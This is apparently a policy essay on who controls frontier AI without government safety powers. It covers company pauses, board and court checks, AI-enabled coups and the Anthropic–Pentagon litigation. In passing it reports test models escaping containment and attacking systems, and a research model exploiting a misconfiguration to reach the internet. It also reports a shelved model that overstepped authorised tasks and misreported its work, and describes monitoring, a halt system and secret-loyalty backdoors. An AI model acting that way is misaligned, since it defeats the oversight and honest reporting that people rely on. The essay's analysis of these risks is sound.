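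Today no American official or executive can slow down the whole AI industry. People who fear that power are therefore right that withholding it from government removes it. The companies then race at a speed that nobody chose. This could easily be worse than having a regulator, but it doesn't mean the companies have taken over the control a regulator would have had.

### Does competition disperse control?

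The control that a regulator doesn't get may already be spread out. Several companies train frontier models, and a customer who distrusts one can go to another. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that frontier AI has no single centre of control, because no organisation controls the whole chain from chips and models to users. Governments decide what to buy, investors decide what to finance, and hospitals and banks decide which systems to rely on.

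However, most of these people can only decline to take part. A hospital that refuses to buy a model protects its patients from the model's mistakes, but not from a cyberattack by somebody who did buy it. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no frontier developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Outsiders can sometimes detect a problem and often challenge a decision, but they can rarely stop or reverse one.

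Whether more competitors make the world safer depends on the danger. Having five competing companies instead of one makes it much less likely that a single company will get far enough ahead to dictate to everyone else, but more likely that some company will release a catastrophic model by mistake. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one of the five does is about 23%. Competition also gives each company less control over its own pace, since one that pauses may fall behind the rest.

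The AI Futures Project's plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as an attempt to keep the whole process reversible. But it combines dispersal with a slowdown that governments enforce, so it isn't evidence that an unregulated market would stay competitive.

Control over frontier AI is concentrated within each company, where a few executives decide about each model and outsiders can seldom stop them. The companies compete, and no single one controls the industry, though one that pulled far enough ahead could.

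### Is state power different in kind?

Many people who favour withholding could accept all of this and still consider governments more dangerous than companies. A government can jail people, tax them and send soldiers to their homes. Customers can leave a company much more easily than citizens can leave a country. A government can intervene when a company abuses its power, but there is usually nobody above the government to stop its own abuses. Governments also carried out the worst mass killings of the twentieth century. So it might be reasonable to tolerate quite reckless companies rather than give the state any more power.

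*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides power into five kinds: economic, epistemic (roughly, power over what people know), narrative (power over the stories they believe), authoritative and physical. Frontier developers have a lot of economic power and growing influence over what people know and believe. Governments have some of each of these, along with most of the lawful authority and physical force. An official with a veto over models and colleagues who run the police and the tax service could all put pressure on the same company at once.

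The philosopher Philip Pettit has spent decades studying how to live with a state this strong. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party and understands freedom as the absence of domination. The central image in his *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* is a person facing several open doors, with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. She isn't free even if he never shuts one, because she gets through only as long as he lets her.

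This supports part of the objection. An official who could block any model at his own discretion would dominate developers even if he never blocked one, because they would have to keep him happy. His good record so far would do little to reassure them. But the same reasoning applies to companies, and Pettit gives the example of an employer who may fire workers at will. Anthropic probably made the public safer by keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general release, but that safety depended on the goodwill of a few executives.

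The concept of domination fits some AI risks better than others. A company that could use its models to spy on critics or ruin competitors would dominate them. A company that carelessly released a model that helped criminals shut down a hospital would endanger the patients but not control them.

Pettit distinguishes domination by private parties from domination by the state. People need a state to protect them from private domination, but a state strong enough to do that is probably strong enough to dominate them itself. He would leave the state its power but remove as much of its discretion as possible, through the rule of law, entrenched rights, courts, a free press, protest and elections. These controls pass his "tough-luck test" if people who lose from a decision have reason to think they were unlucky, and no reason to think that somebody hostile or indifferent to their interests was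 in charge.

Suppose an official blocks a developer's model. The developer could put the decision down to tough luck if the official had to publish his safety reasons and apply the same threshold to its rivals, and if a court could overturn him within weeks, but not if he needed no reasons and the developer had just criticised the president. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* makes a similar point about the Federal Reserve. On the republican account, the considerable discretion Congress has delegated to the Fed doesn't reduce anyone's freedom as long as the Fed remains answerable for pursuing publicly understood goals by permitted means.

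These controls have to work even when somebody powerful wants to get around them. A court ruling that takes a year does not help a developer whose model is obsolete in six months. Pettit explains what a safe power would look like, but whether a particular government could be trusted with one is a factual question. If it could not, the objection stands, at least against the strongest powers.

Hale argued that private power depends on state force. When a government protects property, he said, it forces everyone except the owner to keep away unless the owner consents. A worker with no money is not allowed to eat other people's food or farm their land, so in Hale's view property law coerces him into factory work on some owner's terms.

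Frontier models are company property. The police could arrest an engineer who posted her company's newest model online because she thought it should belong to everyone, or who deleted it because she thought it was too dangerous to exist. The executives' decisions hold partly because the state will punish anyone who overrides them. If a regulator has no authority to order a stop, the state still uses its force to back those decisions.

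That doesn't make the two kinds of power equal. Hale insisted that calling something coercive does not condemn it. The officer who arrests the engineer only enforces a general rule, while an official with a veto decides whether a model is released. That is a good reason to prefer the company if the official's motives are in doubt. Some private power also doesn't come from the law. Hale noted that workers can withhold their labour whether or not the law helps them, and a developer with good encryption and closely held expertise could similarly keep a model to itself.

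The weakest part of the objection is its claim that a government can always intervene against a company. A government can intervene only if it finds out about a problem in time and has some means of stopping it. Withholding disclosure and testing powers makes both less likely, so people who count on the state to intervene have a reason to want it to have at least those powers.

### How much control moves

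State power deserves extra weight in the comparison because a government has police and prosecutors. But it has them with or without AI safety powers, so the comparison should weigh how much each new power would add.

A disclosure requirement would give a vindictive president little to use, and withholding it mainly makes problems harder for everyone outside the company to detect. Authority to order a company to stop would give a president more, since officials would share in decisions that the company now makes alone. A licensing scheme for computing power would give a president the most. Withholding the licensing scheme would remove a good deal of control outright, although chip suppliers would keep some of their own.

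The argument therefore still holds, but in a weaker form than its premises suggest. Withholding a power changes who controls frontier AI, but how much depends on the power and the country, so anyone who relies on the argument has to show the change in each case. They need to start with a real decision, find out who would make it without a regulator, and ask who could detect, challenge, stop and reverse a mistake.

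## Frontier developers deciding for themselves

If governments lack AI safety powers, frontier developers hold power over frontier AI by default, because they already have the models, the computers that run them and the staff who know how they work.

Very few companies develop frontier AI. In November 2026, a coalition of nonprofits sued five of them in a San Francisco court to stop frontier development: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Dario Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Joining them is very expensive. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on more than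 100,000 specialised chips (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed deals for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

A developer can sell a model, restrict it, keep it for internal use or stop training it. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly chose to hold something back, and those decisions are the best available evidence of how developers use this control.

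### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview could find "zero-days", which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. An attacker who has one can break into machines running that program until somebody notices and writes a fix. A defender with the same model can find the flaw first and repair it, so a lot depended on who got the model first.

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to give defenders access to its model. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it let a handful of critical-infrastructure providers use the model and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems, according to Just Security.

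No American official had an AI-specific power to overrule this decision, although the Trump administration was openly at odds with Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The European Union's AI Act required developers to reduce serious risks, but Just Security notes that enforcement would not start until August and that the act doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. The decision also didn't bind rivals, so a competitor with an equally capable model could have sold it to anyone.

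Anthropic's choice was probably a good one, but it gave the company unusual power over everybody else's security, because its executives decided whose systems would be repaired first. A hospital chain or water company they left out had nobody to appeal to, whereas a public agency drawing up the same list would normally have to give reasons and face a court if those reasons were bad.

Anthropic could refuse to sell the model, but its control over who used it also turned out to be incomplete. Within weeks, reports emerged that a group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos and other Anthropic models.

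### OpenAI's pauses

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI models had broken out of their contained environments during tests. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks. (Press reports differ on whether the pause was in July or August.) OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company then resumed smaller-scale work but held back its large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI restarted the biggest run on August 28.

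Meanwhile, OpenAI worried that Astra might be too good at hacking. It slowed the release in early August and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the top danger level in its Preparedness Framework, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also said its safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, reserving the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

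So OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model against it and judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The judgement could still be right. OpenAI also designed and ran a test modelled on the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its previous model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

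The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The public apparently learned of the pause about five days after it began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quoted the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", but he could neither prevent OpenAI from pausing nor have required it to pause.

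At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not met the company's safety standards. It fell short in areas including keeping within the tasks users had authorised and accurately reporting what it had done. Several scientists welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, found it peculiar that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed it but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

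In November, OpenAI published an account of the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Models must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. Monitors track everything its frontier research models do, and a system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The output also stops if Control Room fails. These safeguards make it easier for OpenAI to detect and stop a problem with its own models, but they give nobody outside the company a way to stop OpenAI. Even an employee who thinks the public should hear about an incident has to take any disagreement to OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group.

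### Anthropic's delays and their critics

Anthropic once had a stricter rule than any of these. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training a model that crossed a capability threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026. One executive said this was partly because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

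Anthropic has slowed down anyway, at times of its own choosing. Over the summer it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to work such as alignment.

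Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. The mathematician Olle Häggström was deeply unimpressed by the waiting period. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI. Six 14-day waits would then gain humanity less than three months, even if all progress stopped during each one. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

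Lifland is more favorable to the waiting period and more critical of the pretraining delay. His group's model predicts that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. It predicts that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic would continue its research in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

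Amodei and Lifland are partly measuring different things. Anthropic could lose a lot of customers by releasing a new model six weeks late without doing much to change when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic has also been speeding up. A few weeks before the announcement, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

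Still, these decisions count against treating developers as simply reckless. Two companies in a very close race gave up time and probably revenue, and some of the decisions, including the restrictions on Mythos and the November delay, did not follow an accident.

In every case, though, the company decided when to stop and when it had done enough. No regulator could have overruled it, and no rival had to follow. The record is also a biased sample, because companies announce when they stop. If an executive saw a worrying test result and carried on, the public probably doesn't know. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan interviewed, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

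### Why the chief executives said they couldn't slow down alone

Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the same first step as Anthropic, giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right, though the details still needed work.

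The executives were in a difficult position because each could slow only their own company. As an invented example, suppose two equally advanced companies are racing and there is a 10% chance that one of them causes a catastrophe. If both slowed down, the chance would fall to 4%. If only one did, the other would set the pace and the chance would fall only to 9%. A company that slowed alone would lose its place at the frontier and reduce the risk by one percentage point, while an agreement to slow together would reduce it by six and keep the companies level. An executive who sincerely wants a slowdown could therefore keep racing.

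But one percentage point is a lot if the catastrophe kills everyone, because one percent of eight billion people is 80 million. On these numbers, slowing down alone would hurt the company badly but still be well worth it for the world, which is roughly Häggström's point.

The executives' argument also depends on the claim that slowing down alone wouldn't reduce the risk at all. Amodei makes a similar claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that a careful company can raise other companies' standards, and can do so more effectively when it is in the lead. If Anthropic fell behind, a less careful company might set the standard, and the 9% in the example could become 11%. Which number is closer depends on how much rivals copy Anthropic's caution and how much they copy its speed, and nobody has measured either.

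An agreement among the companies to slow down together could be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly can look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

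Even if the subscribers lose, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the kind of agreement David Sacks told the executives to make. The subscribers' complaint has some basis, because leading companies that agree to slow down could also be protecting their profits, and customers can't easily tell a safety pause from a cartel. A regulator could order the same slowdown without any agreement among the companies.

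### What checks the executives

Boards of directors have the legal power to fire a chief executive, but the decision may not last. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats. A board that wanted to stop a dangerous training run against the wishes of a popular chief executive would presumably take this into account. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for getting that balance wrong.

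Anthropic gained many new shareholders when it went public on November 19, raising $81 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October, expected investors to push for speed because they had already priced it in. Yet the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. One day's trading proves little, and investors may have thought the delay too short to matter. The deeper problem is that shareholders can lose only what they invested, while everybody else would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Shareholders therefore have reason to worry about an accident that ruins the company, but no financial reason to care whether it does $1 trillion or $10 trillion of damage.

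Employees are probably the best check inside the companies, because they see problems early and are hard to replace. In July, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Nolan reports that some in the industry saw the summer's training pauses as a direct result of the letter, but both companies had just had embarrassing incidents and might have paused anyway.

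The letter's signatories include some of the people with the most influence over these companies, and by asking the government for help they also admitted that they couldn't slow the industry themselves. Employees may not want what the public wants, either. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions reporting that some Anthropic staff expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected that idea and disputed the reporting.

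Customers can leave a developer they distrust, but they mostly choose a model for how well it works. A company that pauses risks losing them to a rival with a better model, so customers push developers toward speed rather than caution. Customers are also badly informed, like the households buying heaters in the earlier example, because they can't see how carefully a company secures its internal tests.

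Courts can compel a company to act. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The attack had not triggered SB 53, California's frontier AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, publicly available information and redacted messages.

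OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but the case illustrates how courts check developers. The attorney general sued four months after the attack, over harm already done, and says he still can't get a full list of incidents. If he wins, the order will bind only OpenAI.

The nonprofits' lawsuit is more ambitious because it asks a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models. Unlike a company's own pause, such an order would also bind its rivals. But a judge would have good reason to hesitate, since granting the request would make a single judge in San Francisco the regulator of frontier AI, with no technical staff and no detailed instructions from a legislature.

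Rivalry does some good too. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that other companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the recruiting tactic works. But he points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so encourages others to join both races. He thinks Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate. Rivals give up fairly little by copying a visible practice such as admitting outside evaluators, but they would give up much more by copying a long pause, and a company that declined to pause would get ahead.

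### Seizing power from inside a company

So far, the danger has been a company that makes a mistake. An executive could also use a frontier model deliberately to take power.

Anyone trying to overthrow a government has always needed soldiers to occupy the capital and officials to keep the ministries running, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a leader whose soldiers and officials are AI systems doesn't have to persuade them. Heads of government could exploit this, but two of the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe can begin inside an AI company.

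One is a secret loyalty. Suppose a chief executive and three engineers train a model to serve the executive's interests when a big enough opportunity arises and to behave normally the rest of the time. The model passes its safety tests, and the company sells it to ministries, banks and manufacturers of military drones. The model also helps train its successors, which may inherit the loyalty. Years later, the executive has AI agents inside most of the institutions that would have to resist him, and the people who run those institutions think the agents work for them.

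The other route is exclusive access, since a company usually has its best model to itself for some time. If that model is far better than any human at hacking, strategy and persuasion, the few people who control it could use it to gather money, secrets and allies, and become very hard to remove before outsiders understand what is happening. A small lead over rivals limits how far they could get, but if AI research speeds up enough, a three-month lead could mean an enormous difference in ability.

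Restricting a dangerous model for safety reasons can make this problem worse. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, which denied it to criminals but left a very powerful hacking tool with the company's own staff and some chosen partners. The same is true of the abilities OpenAI reserved for testers. This is a reason to let somebody outside the company see how its own people use such models, not a reason to release them to everyone.

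There is no public evidence that anyone at an AI company has tried any of this, and a full coup would require models that can replace most of the people past coups needed. But the ordinary checks would weaken as such models arrived. An engineer who notices something odd can refuse to continue or call a journalist, but a company that has automated its research employs fewer engineers who might notice. The monitoring that OpenAI has built up since the Hugging Face attack might catch a junior employee misusing a model, but it is less likely to catch an executive who can decide what it excludes.

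Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to oversee frontier projects more closely. Outsiders would need to know what a company's internal models can do, inspect how it trained them and keep records of internal use that no executive could edit. Most of this oversight is disclosure and testing, so a regulator could provide it without authority to block releases. An audit might still miss a well-hidden loyalty. The auditors would also have to be independent of the government's leaders, because an AI company's help would be very useful to a president who wanted to stay in power illegally.

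## Governments acting through older powers

A president doesn't need an AI safety law to get something from a frontier developer. The government can withhold its business, declare a supplier dangerous, order companies to produce for national defence, or make threats. Congress wrote the laws behind these powers for other purposes and didn't design their limits with frontier AI in mind.

Government purchasing is the most ordinary of these powers. An agency can refuse to buy a model or insist on its own terms, but a developer that doesn't need the money can walk away. A national security designation goes further because it can also force the government's contractors to stop doing business with the developer.

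The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets a president make companies accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers. President Biden instead used it for the reporting requirement in his 2023 executive order, because no AI statute let him require such reports. A later president could try to use it to give the military priority access to a cloud provider's chips, which would slow any developer that had to wait for them. This would do much of what a licensing scheme for computing power would do, without Congress having to pass one.

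A government needs no statute to apply informal pressure, which often leaves a court nothing to review. In early 2026, the Trump administration used or threatened all of these against Anthropic.

### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon made an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company already had a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The terms had always forbidden the Pentagon to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

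In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law. If he was right about surveillance, "all lawful uses" would include some surveillance that is lawful only because Congress hasn't yet forbidden it.

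The Pentagon also had a reasonable complaint. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the military. Voters can replace a president who uses AI badly in a war, but not Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

However, the "veto" consisted of promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. So although it could complain or decline to supply the next model, it had almost no effective control over how the Pentagon used Claude.

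On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from other agencies and the military's partners. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to serve without the restrictions. Lin later said the two threats contradict each other because they treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Hegseth carried out only the first, so the dispute left open whether the act can force a developer to supply a model on terms it has rejected.

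Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the label and announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that rule would have barred a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customer emails.

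OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Competition among developers usually protects customers, and here it made it easier for the government, as the customer, to bypass a company that had refused.

### Lin's ruling of August 27

Hegseth had issued the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures challenged in her court on March 26, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. In August, she ruled permanently against most of them.

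The law in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2011, when Congress was worried about attacks on the Pentagon's computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system, for example by hiding malicious functions in it. Lin held that a supplier openly arguing about a contract doesn't fit this definition.

The Pentagon had also skipped the law's safeguards. The secretary must determine that less intrusive measures won't work and tell Congress which ones he considered, but Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed none. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The one in the file was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. The morning after Hegseth formalized the label,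 Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and the Fifth by denying the company a fair hearing beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to impose the boycott on contractors. By then, more than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin also noted that the Pentagon could enforce the boycott by quietly giving future contracts to firms that had dropped Anthropic. A court order would do little to prevent this, because a firm that loses a contract may never learn why.

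Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon, still thought she had gone too far. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that she gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty of relying on a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to change vendors, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury also had to stop using Claude.

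### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). A company excluded under it has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic petitioned and lost by two votes to one.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion at length, shows how much broader this law is. The law covers risk from "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but he held that the definition depends on what the company does and requires no bad motive. When Anthropic pointed out that it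 had no remote kill switch, he answered that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one in training.

A customer that depends on a supplier's next model is exposed to whatever the supplier decides in the meantime. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

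But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests and will release new versions, so on the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably exclude any of them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", limited it to deceptive and subversive acts. Otherwise, she warned, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

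### How the rulings fit together

The courts don't disagree about the wording of the laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the 2011 law's narrower definition, which doesn't control cases under the 2018 law.

Their views on the Constitution are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that he had excluded it for refusing a contract term. Lin saw no urgency that could excuse acting without a hearing. The D.C. Circuit thought the need for speed did excuse it, and that Anthropic had a fair chance to respond afterwards.

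The courts may have differed partly because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the boycott, which are much harder to explain as a disagreement over contract terms. But Hegseth issued both labels at the same time, and both rested largely on Michael's memo, so one court has probably misread Hegseth's motive.

| Measure | Legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label under the 2011 law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Lin struck it down |
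| Label under the 2018 law | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | In force, upheld by the D.C. Circuit |
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | A presidential directive | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Lin struck it down |

In practice, the surviving label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, whether the Pentagon or a contractor would be using it. Contractors may still use Claude on work that isn't for the Pentagon, as the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 made clear. That order also refused to suspend the label while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's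 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The label was therefore in force for more than six months before the court decided whether it was lawful. (In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos anyway.)

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

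### Does the dispute favour new powers or count against them?

The federal government acted against Anthropic in February 2026 even though no federal official had AI safety powers. On one reading, this shows that denying officials a limited power over AI leaves them with older powers that lack such limits. A law written for AI could at least define what counts as dangerous and require officials to prove the danger.

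The two labels are the best evidence for this reading. Hegseth relied on much the same grounds for both, but only the one issued under a broad law survived in court. The other, issued under a narrow law with detailed safeguards, did not. Different judges heard the cases, which weakens the comparison, but the D.C. Circuit's "no quarrel" remark suggests that the wording of the laws partly explains the different outcomes.

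Hegseth could use both laws at once. An official with several powers can choose the one with the weakest limits, so a carefully written AI statute would not protect anyone from the 2018 law unless it also restricted that law's use. The Pentagon also wanted Claude to do more than Anthropic would allow, not to stop an unsafe model, so a power to block dangerous releases would not have replaced the label. The case shows that older powers are easy to misuse, but it is poor evidence that a new power would replace them.

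The opposite reading is that a government that behaves like this shouldn't get more power. If officials could also have blocked Anthropic's next model, Amodei would have had to weigh his two restrictions against the company's ability to release anything. Anthropic survived the label and went public eight months later because it could still sell to everyone else, but it might not have survived a year without a new model.

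This is a strong argument against giving stop authority to officials who take orders from the president, and a stronger one against giving them control of computing power. It is a much weaker argument against disclosure or testing. An unfavourable test result could give a vindictive official a pretext, but Michael produced a pretext in four pages without any test results.

The right reading depends on whether officials would use a new power instead of the older ones or in addition to them. Suppose that, over one presidential term, officials use procurement law to punish four developers for political reasons. If Congress gave them stop authority and they still punished four, some of them with the new power, it would have added no victims, though the punishments might have been more severe. If they punished seven, there would have been three more victims. In either case, any added harm would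 have to be weighed against the dangerous models the power had stopped.

There are no such cases for frontier AI, but presidents already have both kinds of power over drug and aircraft makers, which need federal approval for their products and sell to the government. A researcher could check whether approvals took longer for companies that had criticised the president than for similar companies that hadn't, whether officials dealing with those industries resort to procurement law less often, and how quickly courts reverse them. If approvals showed no sign of retaliation and officials did not use the older powers, that would favour giving officials a bounded power over AI. Delays that followed criticism would favour withholding it. Motive is hard to prove, but Lin's ruling inferred it from the timing, the government's changing explanations and Michael's friendly email.

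### After a disaster

The dispute with Anthropic took place in fairly calm conditions. But if an AI system shut down hospitals in five states and hundreds of patients died, the public would expect the president to act that day, and he would have no AI statute defining what he may do.

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so.

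A 1947 law gave Truman a power made for this purpose. He could have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days, but he chose not to. Having a bounded power available didn't stop him from improvising a takeover, but it helped to end the takeover, because several of the justices relied on the fact that Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in such disputes and had decided against it. A president who seized an AI company today could argue that Congress had never addressed such seizures.

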